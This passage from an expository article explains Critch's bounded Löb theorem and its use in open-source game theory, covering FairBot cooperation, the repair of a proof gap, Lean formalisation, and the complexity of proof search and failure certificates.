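6. For large k, this total is below f(k), so p[k] has a proof within the budget f(k). The theorem's hypothesis then gives p[k]. S has now shown, for all k past some bound, that □_g(k) Ψ[k] implies p[k]. By step 1, that implication is equivalent to Ψ[k], so S has proved Ψ[k] for all these k.
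7. The proof in step 6 is again a single text that covers all large k. Putting in the digits of a particular k, as in step 2, gives a proof of Ψ[k] with at most c lg k symbols. Since g(k) outgrows this, Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols when k is large. What was a supposition in step 3 is now established, and p[k] follows by step 6.

The function g(k) should grow faster than every fixed multiple of lg k, because the constant in step 7 depends on the text of the whole argument, which includes the definition of g. With g(k) = 50 lg k, for example, the resulting proof of Ψ[k] might need 60 lg k symbols.

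Suppose k has 1,000 binary digits, so that k is more than 10^300. Then g(k) = (lg k)² is about one million. If confirming a proof multiplies its length by ten, step 4 takes about ten million symbols, and the total in step 5 is about eleven million plus some multiple of 1,000. That is a long proof, but it is far shorter than the limit of more than 10^300 symbols. The argument works because a program can specify an enormous limit in very few symbols, and most of the proof's length depends on how many symbols that takes.

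### FairBot against itself

To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot(k), let p[k] be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" and let f(k) = k. The hypothesis follows from the source code because, if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds one and the program returns C. A single proof in S establishes this for all k.

The theorem then gives a threshold k₂ above which S proves p[k]. One fixed proof covers every such k, so the proof for a particular k needs only a constant number of symbols plus a multiple of lg k. That length is a shrinking share of the budget as k grows, so for large k the proof fits and both searches succeed.

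It does not matter how long S's proof of the hypothesis is. Duclaux and colleagues show that S proves the hypothesis by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that S proves any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying its axioms. They do not write out a derivation, so the proof's length is unknown. But that length does not change with k, so it can only raise the threshold.

The theorem can also make programs defect. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They gave as an example that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, which seems reasonable, since CooperateBot never defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID(k) instead defects against every program once k is large enough:

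1. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID(k) looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is logically the same as "p or q".
2. A proof of p is almost a proof of "p or q". So if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID(k) finds what it is looking for and defects, which makes p true.
3. S can prove this for all large k, so by the bounded Löb theorem S proves p.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. No sound system proves that DIMCID(k) cooperates, so FairBot(k) defects against it as well. This settled another match that Critch and colleagues had left open. Critch's 2016 announcement had already reported a similar result for IndignationBot, a program that defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

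### Different programs and different budgets

The theorem also covers two differently written FairBots with the same budget k. As in the unbounded argument, p[k] is the statement "both programs cooperate". Turning a proof of "A and B" into a proof of A takes an extra line, which adds on the order of lg k symbols. A joint proof that used the entire budget would leave no room for this line. Taking f(k) = k/2 in the theorem leaves room, and half of k still outgrows E(c lg k) when E is a polynomial. This is one reason to state the theorem for a general budget function.

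Unequal budgets cause a more serious problem. Let FairBot(m) play FairBot(n), where n is vastly larger than m. FairBot(m) needs a proof of the sentence "FairBot(n) cooperates with FairBot(m)", which contains the number n. If n has more than m binary digits and no shorter description, the sentence alone is longer than m symbols, so FairBot(m) cannot find a proof within its limit and defects. Such opponents exist for any fixed m, so raising both budgets past some threshold does not guarantee cooperation.

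Critch's remedy is to let a program spend more on opponents with longer source code:

```
def FairBot(k)(opponent):
    budget = k + G(length(opponent))
    if proof_search(budget, "opponent(FairBot(k)) = C"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Critch calls a family of programs A(k) G-fair if S proves the following for every k and every opponent: if "the opponent cooperates with A(k)" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, then A(k) cooperates with that opponent. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function that sets the extra allowance. The definition requires only that S can prove this about the program's behaviour, however the program reaches its decision.

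The theorem on G-fair programs requires k to outgrow E(c lg k) for every c, as before, and G(ℓ) to outgrow E(cℓ) for every c. If both conditions hold, then for any two G-fair families A and B there is a number r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. When E is linear, G(ℓ) = ℓ² grows fast enough.

A proof about A(m) and B(n) has to mention both m and n, so the lengths in the argument grow with lg m + lg n. A(m)'s basic budget of m symbols leaves enough room to mention m. The code of B(n) contains the digits of n, so it has at least about lg n symbols, and the allowance G provides the extra room needed when the opponent's n is large. Neither program has to be given the other's budget in advance or have a similar one.

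A G-fair program can still be exploited. CooperateBot, for example, is G-fair for every G because it cooperates whether or not a proof exists. A program is both G-fair and unexploitable if it cooperates when, and only when, it finds a proof within its budget that the opponent cooperates. Such a program cooperates with other G-fair programs because it is G-fair, and it can't be exploited because S is sound.

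PrudentBot is not G-fair, since it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove. Critch's theorem therefore does not cover PrudentBot, one of the main agents in the 2014 paper. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs too, but in 2021 they added a note to the paper that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. Critch had already published the case of two FairBots in a 2019 journal article, so the note probably refers to the rest of the paper, including PrudentBot.

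### What the proof system has to provide

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions. Critch and colleagues later listed four of them without choosing a particular system. In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues chose a concrete system and checked what it provides. Their system, S, consists of Peano Arithmetic, two constants for the actions C and D, and an axiom setting one constant to 0 and the other to 1.

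| Condition on S | Status in the concrete system |
|---|---|
| S can express every computable function | Holds, because S extends Peano Arithmetic |
| S can write the number k in about lg k symbols | Holds, because S writes numbers in binary |
| S can abbreviate long expressions | The proof does not need it |
| S can confirm a proof of ℓ symbols with a proof of length proportional to ℓ | Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 |

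The first two conditions are standard, though the second can fail if numbers are written wastefully. If k were written as a row of k strokes, for example, no proof within FairBot(k)'s budget could mention FairBot(k). The third is a convenience. Without abbreviations, the extra line in step 3 must state Y in full, but the proof of "X implies Y" already contains Y, so the extra line at most doubles that proof's length.

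The fourth condition is much harder to meet. A program can check a proof quickly, but in S the same check has to be a proof about numbers. Apart from the two action constants, the language of S has symbols only for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and "less than". The proof being checked becomes a single large number, and each statement about its lines becomes a statement about sums and products. Critch had guessed that this expansion is linear, and Critch and colleagues made that an assumption. If the expansion were exponential, the theorem would no longer apply to a program with a budget of k.

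Duclaux and colleagues proved that E(ℓ) is at most a polynomial of degree 16 for their system, so a proof ten times as long may need a confirmation up to 10^16 times as long. This is far worse than the linear bound, but it is good enough because the argument only confirms proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of lg k. Raising such a length to the sixteenth power gives another fixed power of lg k, which k eventually exceeds. If k has 1,000 binary digits and g(k) is one million, step 4 now takes up to 10^96 symbols, ignoring constant factors, which is still far below the budget of more than 10^300 symbols. Unequal budgets would need a larger allowance than before, such as G(ℓ) = ℓ^17.

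Step 4 requires a bound on the length of each confirmation, and it also requires S itself to prove, for all k at once, that the confirmations exist and stay within the bound. Most of the work went into this second requirement. The whole development is about 159,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. Duclaux and colleagues first proved the bounded Löb theorem and FairBot's cooperation in 23,000 lines, assuming bounded inner necessitation. They then proved that assumption in another 96,000 lines, which made both results unconditional.

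AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of this code over about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so a reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust the agents, but does have to check that the formal statements mean what they should. To help with this, Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which every result depends, including those of proof length, bounded provability and what a program plays. They add no axioms to Lean's standard three.

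### Non-standard numbers and a gap in the proof

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised an early objection to Critch's theorem. Stevens accepted that the theorem might well be correct but argued that its threshold could turn out to be a non-standard number, one larger than every ordinary whole number. Such numbers exist in non-standard models, which satisfy the axioms of Peano Arithmetic just as the ordinary whole numbers do. S proves only what is true in all of these models, including the ordinary whole numbers, so it cannot distinguish between them. If the threshold were non-standard, two FairBots would cooperate only with budgets that no actual program could have.

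The order of the quantifiers answers this objection. The argument for the theorem takes place outside S and produces an ordinary number k₂, and S then proves a sentence that contains the digits of k₂. If S proved only that some threshold exists, that would leave open what kind of number it is. For any ordinary k above k₂, substituting the digits of k gives an ordinary finite text, and FairBot(k) searches through ordinary texts. Whether the search finds that text does not depend on what other structures satisfy the axioms of S.

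Non-standard numbers do cause a problem elsewhere in the argument. Levine reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Levine had asked the model to audit a large collection of open problems that another AI model had written, and it found the gap while checking one about the size of the cooperation threshold. It also proposed a repair, which Levine lists as MAIS-P2 in the *Math for AI Safety* repository, a public collection of open problems and research. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July.

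Levine does not describe the gap in detail, but asks mathematicians to establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. This phrase points to steps 6 and 7, which say that one length is smaller than another for all k past some bound. The growth condition makes these inequalities true for ordinary numbers. But the argument uses them as lines in a proof inside S, so S must be able to prove them. A true statement about how fast a function grows may be unprovable in S. The 2016 preprint infers the inequalities inside S directly from the growth condition.

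An unusual budget function shows that the difference matters. Let p[k] be the statement "no contradiction in S has a proof of at most k symbols", and let f(k) be k if p[k] is true and 0 otherwise. S is consistent, so f(k) always equals k, and it meets the growth condition whenever k does.

1. If p[k] is true, then □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] is true as well.
2. If p[k] is false, then f(k) is 0. Nothing has a proof of 0 symbols, so the premise □_f(k) p[k] is false and the implication holds.
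3. S can carry out this reasoning for all k, so the hypothesis of the theorem is satisfied.
4. The theorem would then have S prove p[k] for all large k. This would prove that S is consistent, which S cannot do.

So the theorem is false if the growth condition only has to be true, rather than provable in S. The budget in the example drops to 0 in the non-standard models where S appears to have a contradiction. S cannot rule those models out, so it cannot prove that f grows. Requiring S to prove the growth condition excludes such functions and makes steps 6 and 7 valid. Levine describes Critch's change as a correction to the hypothesis, and this would be a natural form for such a correction.

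Ordinary FairBots do not use budgets of this kind. With a budget of k, S has to prove that k eventually exceeds the lengths in step 5. If E is a known polynomial, this is an elementary fact about powers of lg k that Peano Arithmetic can prove by induction. If E is known only to be a computable function that grows slowly enough, S may have no such proof. The repaired argument therefore requires an explicit bound on the resources needed to confirm proofs, which Duclaux and colleagues proved.

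The Lean proof available when Levine's paper appeared in September 2026 came from an earlier workshop paper by the same group. Levine describes it as proving a version of the theorem "in a bespoke proof calculus". The November paper replaces that calculus with Peano Arithmetic and the action axiom. Lean would reject a proof that used an unproved inequality inside S, so the gap does not affect the result that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate in this system for all sufficiently large k.

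The Lean version of the theorem is narrower than Critch's. It fixes the budget at k, whereas Critch allowed any function that grows fast enough. The matches that Duclaux and colleagues report are all between programs with the same budget. Cooperation between G-fair programs with unequal budgets still depends on Critch's argument with the corrected hypothesis. If G and E are explicit polynomials, S should also be able to prove the inequalities used in that argument.

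The Lean proof establishes internal domination for FairBot(k) in a specific system, but it shows only that a threshold exists. No one has yet found the explicit number that Levine asks for.

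## How long are the proofs, and what does it cost to find them?

Nobody knows how large k must be before two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate. Results that rest on soundness alone, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot, hold for every k. But when FairBot has to find a proof, Duclaux and colleagues can show only that it succeeds when k is above some threshold, and their argument doesn't determine the threshold's value. The value is unknown even against CooperateBot, where it is the length of one general proof plus the room needed to write k, because nobody has written out the general proof.

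Even if the threshold were known, FairBot would still have to find a proof that fits its budget, and finding one can take far more computation than checking it.

### Where the unknown constants enter

The proof of the bounded Löb theorem uses a second, smaller budget g(k). This budget must be large enough to hold the finished proof of Ψ[k], the sentence that means roughly "if this sentence has a short proof, both programs cooperate", but small enough for S to confirm a proof of g(k) symbols in fewer than k symbols. The theorem applies once k is large enough for g(k) to meet both requirements.

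In Critch's argument, S first proves Ψ for all large k, then substitutes the digits of a particular k. If the general proof has L symbols, the particular one has at most about 2L + lg k. Most of the uncertainty is in L, which includes two derivations in S. One shows from the source code that FairBot cooperates if a short enough proof exists, and the other shows that S can always confirm its own proofs in a bounded number of symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that these derivations exist, without writing them out. The fact about confirmation has a 96,000-line Lean proof, but that proof is about S rather than in S, so it doesn't show how large L is.

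The computation needed to confirm a proof depends on the proof expansion function E. Critch expected E to be linear because each part of a check takes little computation. A computer can store a coded proof in space proportional to its length, and if each line records which earlier lines it uses, checking the line mostly means comparing strings. But a quick check does not guarantee a short proof in S that the check succeeds. The only bound Duclaux and colleagues have on the length of that proof is the degree-16 polynomial.

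### What the threshold might look like

Suppose that S has to confirm a proof of n symbols, where n = lg k, and that this takes n^16 symbols. The budget k is 2^n, so the confirmation fits when n^16 is at most 2^n. At n = 50 it is far too long, since 50^16 is about 10^27 and 2^50 is about 10^15. It fits only from about n = 108, where k = 2^108, a number with 33 decimal digits. If confirming n symbols takes only n symbols, the confirmation fits for every k, and if it takes 10n, it fits from k = 64.

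The table repeats the calculation for longer proofs. Each entry is the budget from which the confirmation fits.

| Length of the proof to confirm | Confirming n symbols costs 10n | Confirming n symbols costs n^16 |
|---|---|---|
| lg k | 2^6 | about 2^108 |
| (lg k)² | 2^10 | 2^256 |
| 3,000,000 + (lg k)² | about 2^25 | about 2^345 |

A proof of length lg k is the simplest case, but the theorem needs g(k) to grow faster than that, and (lg k)² is a natural choice. The last row also includes a fixed allowance of three million symbols for the general proof, based on an invented value of one million for L. Without this allowance, (lg k)² would have to exceed two million, which happens only from about k = 2^1415, even if confirming proofs takes little computation.

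The last row matters most in practice because the finished proof of cooperation contains this kind of confirmation. To get from Ψ to cooperation, S has to confirm its own general proof, which is L symbols long. If the general proof has one million symbols and each takes ten symbols to confirm, the confirmation has ten million symbols, or about 2,000 printed pages. At the degree-16 rate, it could need 10^96 symbols. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could find or store a proof that long.

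These figures are upper bounds, so the true threshold may be far lower. The bounded Löb theorem requires only some polynomial bound on E, so the degree 16 is not an estimate of what confirmation actually requires. The Löbian argument is also only one way to prove that two FairBots cooperate, and a shorter proof of a different kind would work equally well.

Much less is known about how low the threshold could be. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, the length of a proof counts every symbol in every step, so a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. The sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" has to define, in the language of arithmetic, what it means to run one program on another. The length of this sentence alone rules out small budgets, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is closer to a million or to 2^345.

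### Levine's open problem

Suppose S proves □P → P, for some sentence P, with a proof of h symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks the general question behind these calculations, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, given h and the length of P. Levine calls the answer the least overhead in Löb's theorem. The box here has no limit on proof length, so the question is about the original theorem rather than the bounded one.

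The usual proof of Löb's theorem gives an upper bound if one counts symbols along the way:

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Ψ that S proves equivalent to □Ψ → P. S also proves □Ψ → □P. The cost of these proofs depends only on the length of P.
2. Adding the h-symbol proof of □P → P gives □Ψ → P, and therefore Ψ. Call the total length so far m.
3. S now has to prove □Ψ, which it does by confirming the proof of Ψ. This costs at most about E(m).
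4. Since S has already proved □Ψ → P, it now has P, at a total cost of roughly m + E(m).

Given the bound of Duclaux and colleagues, the overhead should be at most a polynomial of degree 16 in m. Levine wants a polynomial with explicit constants for one standard system, which would turn "a possibility theorem into a budget". The constants determine whether a proof fits on a disk. A smaller degree would matter just as much, and nobody has shown that the degree must be close to 16.

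Levine also suggests measuring the smallest k at which two agents cooperate before trying to prove how it grows. One could run a bounded proof search on two fully specified agents in a weak proof system, then repeat it with larger agents to see whether this threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. Critch and colleagues had similarly proposed a bounded version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, so that the Haskell program that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents could also return the budget each agent needs.

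### What it costs to try every string

With 100 printable characters, the alphabetical search must check up to 100^k strings of length k, or 10^40 for k = 20. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to check them all, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

A better enumeration would skip strings that break the rules of the proof language. This leaves fewer choices at each step, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length. Even with only two sensible ways to continue after each symbol, the number of candidate proofs a million symbols long would be 2^1,000,000, which has more than 300,000 digits.

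The search takes longest when it fails. If a proof exists, a search that tries shorter strings first can stop when it finds one, however large the budget. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so FairBot(k) has to check every string of up to k characters before it defects. Raising the budget to ensure cooperation with other FairBots therefore exponentially increases the computation needed for each encounter with a defector.

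### Why a fast general method is unlikely

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, written before complexity theory existed, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how far one can improve on trial and error. *Does resolving PvNP require a paradigm shift?* (2010) quotes the letter. Gödel observed that a machine can decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, and asked how the number of steps grows with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², the machine would need far fewer steps than exhaustive search, roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate proofs or the square of that logarithm.

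Gödel also claimed that no machine could do better than linear growth, and Buss (1995) proved this in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. But a linear lower bound is very weak, and it does not rule out the fast method that Gödel imagined.

The theory of NP-completeness gives the reason to doubt that such a method exists. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though no one has proved it. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Buss proved that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and" and "not".

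This result assumes that the input gives k in unary, as a row of k strokes. The input is then at least as long as the proof being sought, and checking a proposed proof takes polynomial time. FairBot's source code gives k in binary, which is far more compact. A program of a few hundred symbols can set k to 2^345, and a proof of that length would be too long to write down.

FairBot doesn't need the shortest proof, though, only one that fits its budget. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) showed that in Resolution, an important proof system, finding a proof is still hard even when the budget generously allows for longer ones. Resolution is a method for showing that a list of conditions contradict each other. Each condition, or clause, is a set of alternatives, and the only real rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". A proof of contradiction, called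 a refutation, ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Most modern programs for solving logical constraints build on Resolution.

A search method is efficient here if its running time is polynomial in the size of the input plus the length of the shortest refutation. Atserias and Müller proved that Resolution has no efficient search method unless P = NP. They translated an NP-complete problem, whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a formula F, into a question about the length of refutations of a second formula, of size r. If F is satisfiable, the second formula has a refutation of roughly r lines. If F is not satisfiable, every refutation has at least about 2^√r lines. For r = 10,000, that is about 10,000 lines versus about 10^30. An efficient search method would find the short refutation whenever there was one, and so would determine whether F is satisfiable.

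The second formula asserts, in a slightly modified form, that F has a Resolution refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives an easy way to refute this assertion. The assignment must make some alternative true in each line of the supposed refutation, but the empty clause has no alternatives. If F is unsatisfiable, there is no such assignment to use. The hard cases thus involve showing that no proof exists, which a failure certificate also has to show.

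Resolution is much weaker than Peano Arithmetic, but proofs do not seem any easier to find in stronger systems. Atserias and Müller report that Krajíček and Pudlák ruled out efficient proof search in Extended Frege, a powerful system for propositional logic, if RSA encryption is secure.

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method is likely to find every short proof, but a pair of FairBots needs only one proof, of a sentence whose structure their designers know in advance. The results don't show whether proofs are typically easy to find for the sentences that agents meet.

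### Trying the known proof first

Critch and colleagues use this advance knowledge when they suggest that both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first. One agent could send the proof to the other, or both could download it from a third party, so it need not be in the source code.

Checking time grows only in proportion to a proof's length, so a checker that reads a million symbols per second would need half a minute for a proof of 30 million symbols.

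Suppose FairBot tries the string it received and, if that fails, searches all the others. The string then affects how long the program takes but never what it returns. The search through the other strings will never finish in practice, but it can't be deleted, because S's proof that the programs cooperate starts from the fact that FairBot cooperates if any proof within the budget exists. That fact follows from FairBot's code only because the program would eventually try every candidate.

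This is a problem for a designer who wants a program that gives up after an hour. The program is still unexploitable, since it cooperates only when it has a proof. But it might fail to find a short proof in time even when one exists, so the first step of the Löbian argument no longer follows from the source code. Each agent could instead accept only the particular proof it receives. Then A's proof would have to show that B's check succeeds, and B's proof would have to show that A's check succeeds. If each proof did this by confirming the other line by line, each would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

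Imposing the time limit from outside, without changing the code, creates a different problem. If an agent that hasn't answered within an hour counts as defecting, someone could write an opponent that provably cooperates, but only after a pointless computation lasting a trillion years. FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, while its opponent would time out and count as defecting. To be safe, FairBot would need a proof that the opponent cooperates within the hour. The bounded theorem limits only proof length, so it does not directly help with this.

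### Proof-carrying code, and who pays for the proof

Sending a proof along with a program is an established idea in computer security, which George Necula developed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may touch. The program's author then sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient checks the proof against the code it received, and needs to trust only its own checker. The author, who understands the program best, does the harder work of producing the proof once, and each recipient has the easier task of checking it.

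Unlike a safety policy, cooperation involves two programs, so a FairBot's author cannot prove in advance that it will cooperate with an opponent nobody has written yet. Critch's theorem on G-fair programs suggests a way to divide the work. A program is G-fair if it provably cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation has a short enough proof. This is a property of one program, so its author can prove it once and attach the proof. The Löbian argument that derives mutual cooperation from two such proofs is the same for every pair, apart from details that must be filled in each time, so it could be kept in a shared library. For 100 different programs, the authors would need to write 100 fairness proofs instead of a separate proof for each of the 4,950 pairs.

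Critch and colleagues describe an informal counterpart for human institutions called a cooperative affidavit. Two organisations inspect each other's rules and culture, then both sign a document stating that the inspections and the document itself together show that they will cooperate. Most of the labour is in the inspections and the internal reforms that precede them, and the final circular step, in which the document cites itself as evidence, is short.

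Before agents could verify each other's reasoning, they would have to agree on a proof language or a reliable way to translate between their languages. They would also need the same method of turning programs into numbers, since otherwise "A cooperates with B" is a different sentence for each of them. If they use different programming languages, someone has to write a precise mathematical description of both. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between flexible standards and fast verification. If every agent uses the same template, one stored proof covers them all, but this comes close to CliqueBot's text matching. Each encounter requires more new proof as the agents' designs vary more freely.

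FairBot defects when it has no proof, so an opponent with tangled code loses the benefits of cooperation even if it would have cooperated. This gives the opponent a reason to take on the extra work. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards agents for being easy to verify. With the payoffs used earlier, a proof that turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation is worth one point to each side. Either player would give up as much as one point to get it, though each would prefer that the other did the work. For a single encounter, a proof that takes more than two points' worth of work is not worth producing. It becomes worthwhile if the same two programs will meet thousands of times, or if the proof covers many opponents.

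### Can FairBot run on an ordinary computer?

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two copies of FairBot could run on an ordinary retail computer, halt, and cooperate if they used a guided proof search instead of an alphabetical one. They asked for an implementation in HOL or Coq, two established proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs and help people write them). They also asked how different the two programs could be and still cooperate.

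No such implementation appears to have been published. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a 2026 conference paper on a different way to secure cooperation, describes earlier schemes for program equilibrium as either assuming that agents read each other's source code or remaining "pen-and-paper". The Haskell program for modal agents runs, but it evaluates formulas and never searches for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues have a precise model of the bounded programs in Lean, including an evaluator that defines what each program plays. When a program reaches its search, the evaluator's result depends on whether a short enough proof exists, but the evaluator does not look for one. They call running the search "computationally impractical".

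If a programmer supplies the proof in advance, the conjecture depends on whether the proof is small enough to store and read. A proof of 30 million symbols would be easy to store and read. A proof of a trillion symbols would fill a one-terabyte disk, and a checker that read 100 million symbols per second would take almost three hours. A proof anywhere near 10^96 symbols would be impossible to store or read. The conjecture therefore depends on the constants that nobody has worked out, and above all on how much work it takes S to confirm a proof.

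Proofs should be much shorter in HOL or Coq than in Peano Arithmetic, because both systems allow definitions, come with large libraries, and can express in a line what takes pages using only addition and multiplication. But S would then be the logic of HOL or Coq, and someone would have to establish the bound on confirming proofs again for that logic. The programmer would also have to write a proof checker as an ordinary function inside the system, so that the programs could call it and other proofs could refer to it. This would be a lot of work, but none of it looks impossible.

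### AI provers as search methods

When Critch and colleagues wrote, guided search meant using a proof assistant's built-in heuristics. By 2026, language models had become much better guides. In a typical system, the model writes a candidate proof, the proof assistant reports the first errors, and the model revises the proof and tries again, looking up known results as it goes. The model's informed guesses replace blind enumeration, and a bad guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false conclusion, because the proof assistant still checks the result.

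These systems already prove theorems about FairBot and its relatives. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, formalised nine open-source programs in Lean. Nine programs make 45 matches if each also plays itself, and people first proved all 45 outcomes by hand. An AI pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into checked theorems then proved 40 of them again without human help. The test was favourable in one respect, because people had already shown that every outcome had a proof and had built the library that the proofs relied on. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent would have neither advantage.

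The later formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues, most of which AI agents wrote, provides firmer evidence. Its 159,000 lines contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The part on matches between twelve programs takes up about 20,000 lines, or roughly 250 for each of the 78 possible pairings, and decides 69 of them. The other nine depend on the length of the proof that S needs to show that a search fails. That length is an open question in logic, so a better search method alone may not settle them.

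AI systems are also getting better at checking whether code does what someone claims. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, from May 2026, tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean. Given a correct specification, the agent proved that an implementation satisfied it in 87.5% of the problems. FairBot has to solve this kind of problem when its opponent is CooperateBot, or any other program that doesn't search for proofs itself. If the opponent does search for proofs, the problem is different, because the specification then refers back to FairBot.

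AI systems have found long proofs that people care about, despite the hardness results for proof search. But for two programs deciding whether to cooperate once, an effort on the scale of the two-month formalisation in Lean would use far more resources than any ordinary deal is worth.

FairBot's own search needs a different proof from any of these. A Lean proof can show a person that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate for large k. FairBot itself accepts only a proof in S of at most k symbols, and the Lean theorem shows that such a proof exists without writing it down. FairBot could not use the Lean file, because its checker reads a different language. If a designer changed the checker to accept Lean proofs, the bounded theorem would need a new proof for Lean's own logic.

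An AI system could help two FairBots by writing out the derivation in S. This task differs from those in the tests above and would probably be tedious, because the derivation has to spell out in arithmetic how S confirms its own proofs. A conventional program might do most of it by expanding a human-readable argument step by step. Each FairBot would receive the derivation as an ordinary file, check it before trying anything else, and cooperate if it passed. Neither would need to contain the AI system or any information about how it works.

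## Can a program prove that another program's search will fail?

Anyone who has a proof can check it, but when no proof of at most k symbols exists, there is no comparable text to check. An agent could instead check a failure certificate, which is a proof that a search with a given budget finds nothing. The certificate helps only if it is far shorter than a proof that rules out every string in turn.

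Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that short certificates always exist. Deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. If every failed search had a certificate of length polynomial in k, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) recounts a related theorem of Cook and Reckhow, that a proof system can give every propositional tautology a proof of polynomial length only if NP = coNP.

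FairBot(k) needs a certificate of at most k symbols whenever its opponent cooperates by default and defects only if a search succeeds.

### A program that does the opposite of what S proves about it

Duclaux and colleagues show that a failed search with budget k cannot always have a certificate of at most k symbols. Their argument uses a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof that it will defect against its own copy and cooperates if it finds one:

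```
def AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot(k)(AntiBot(k)) = D"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let δ be the sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)".

1. Suppose δ has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so δ is false. But S is sound and proves only truths, so there is no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails, AntiBot defects, and δ is true.
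3. Now suppose that every failed search with budget k has a certificate of at most k symbols, in the form of a proof that the program takes its default action. AntiBot's default action is to defect, so this certificate is a proof of δ.
4. Step 1 excluded such a proof, so the supposition is false.

S does prove δ, by ruling out all the strings, but every proof is longer than k symbols. The argument doesn't show how much longer. It also concerns a program designed to be a hard case, and certificates for more ordinary searches might still fit within k symbols.

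### What a certificate costs

Con(n) is the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove that Con(n) holds for all n.

Any failure certificate is almost a proof of Con(k). A contradiction implies everything, so if S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn that proof into a proof of whatever the search was looking for. A certificate that the search finds nothing therefore also shows that S has no such proof of a contradiction.

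The converse holds when S can easily refute the sentence. For example, FairBot(k) playing DefectBot searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. S has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so if FairBot(k) found its proof, the two together would give a proof of a contradiction at most slightly longer than k symbols. Con(n), for n slightly above k, rules this out, so the certificate is about as hard to produce as a proof of Con(k).

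In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(n) in S has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it is, for Peano Arithmetic among other theories. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the lower bound adapts Gödel's original argument to a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most k symbols". AntiBot's δ is such a sentence, so the argument can continue from there:

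1. Every proof of δ has more than k symbols.
2. If δ did have a proof of at most k symbols, S could confirm that proof in about E(k) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function. It would follow that AntiBot cooperates, which contradicts δ. S would thus contain a contradiction of roughly E(k) symbols.
3. S can carry out step 2 itself, in a number of symbols that is only a power of lg k. Adding this to a proof of Con(n), with n roughly E(k), gives a proof of δ.
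4. Such a proof of Con(n) must therefore have nearly k symbols or more.

If E has degree 16, which is the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved, then a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n^(1/16) symbols. For n = 10^32, that is only about 100, ignoring constant factors. If confirming a proof took only ten times as many symbols as the proof itself, the lower bound would be about n/10. In general, the fewer symbols it takes to confirm that a proof exists, the higher this lower bound on the number needed to show that one doesn't.

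The upper bound comes from an argument in S that covers all the candidate proofs at once. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas together. S proves that the axioms up to that complexity are true, that each rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Therefore no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. The length of this argument is polynomial in n, although the number of candidates is exponential.

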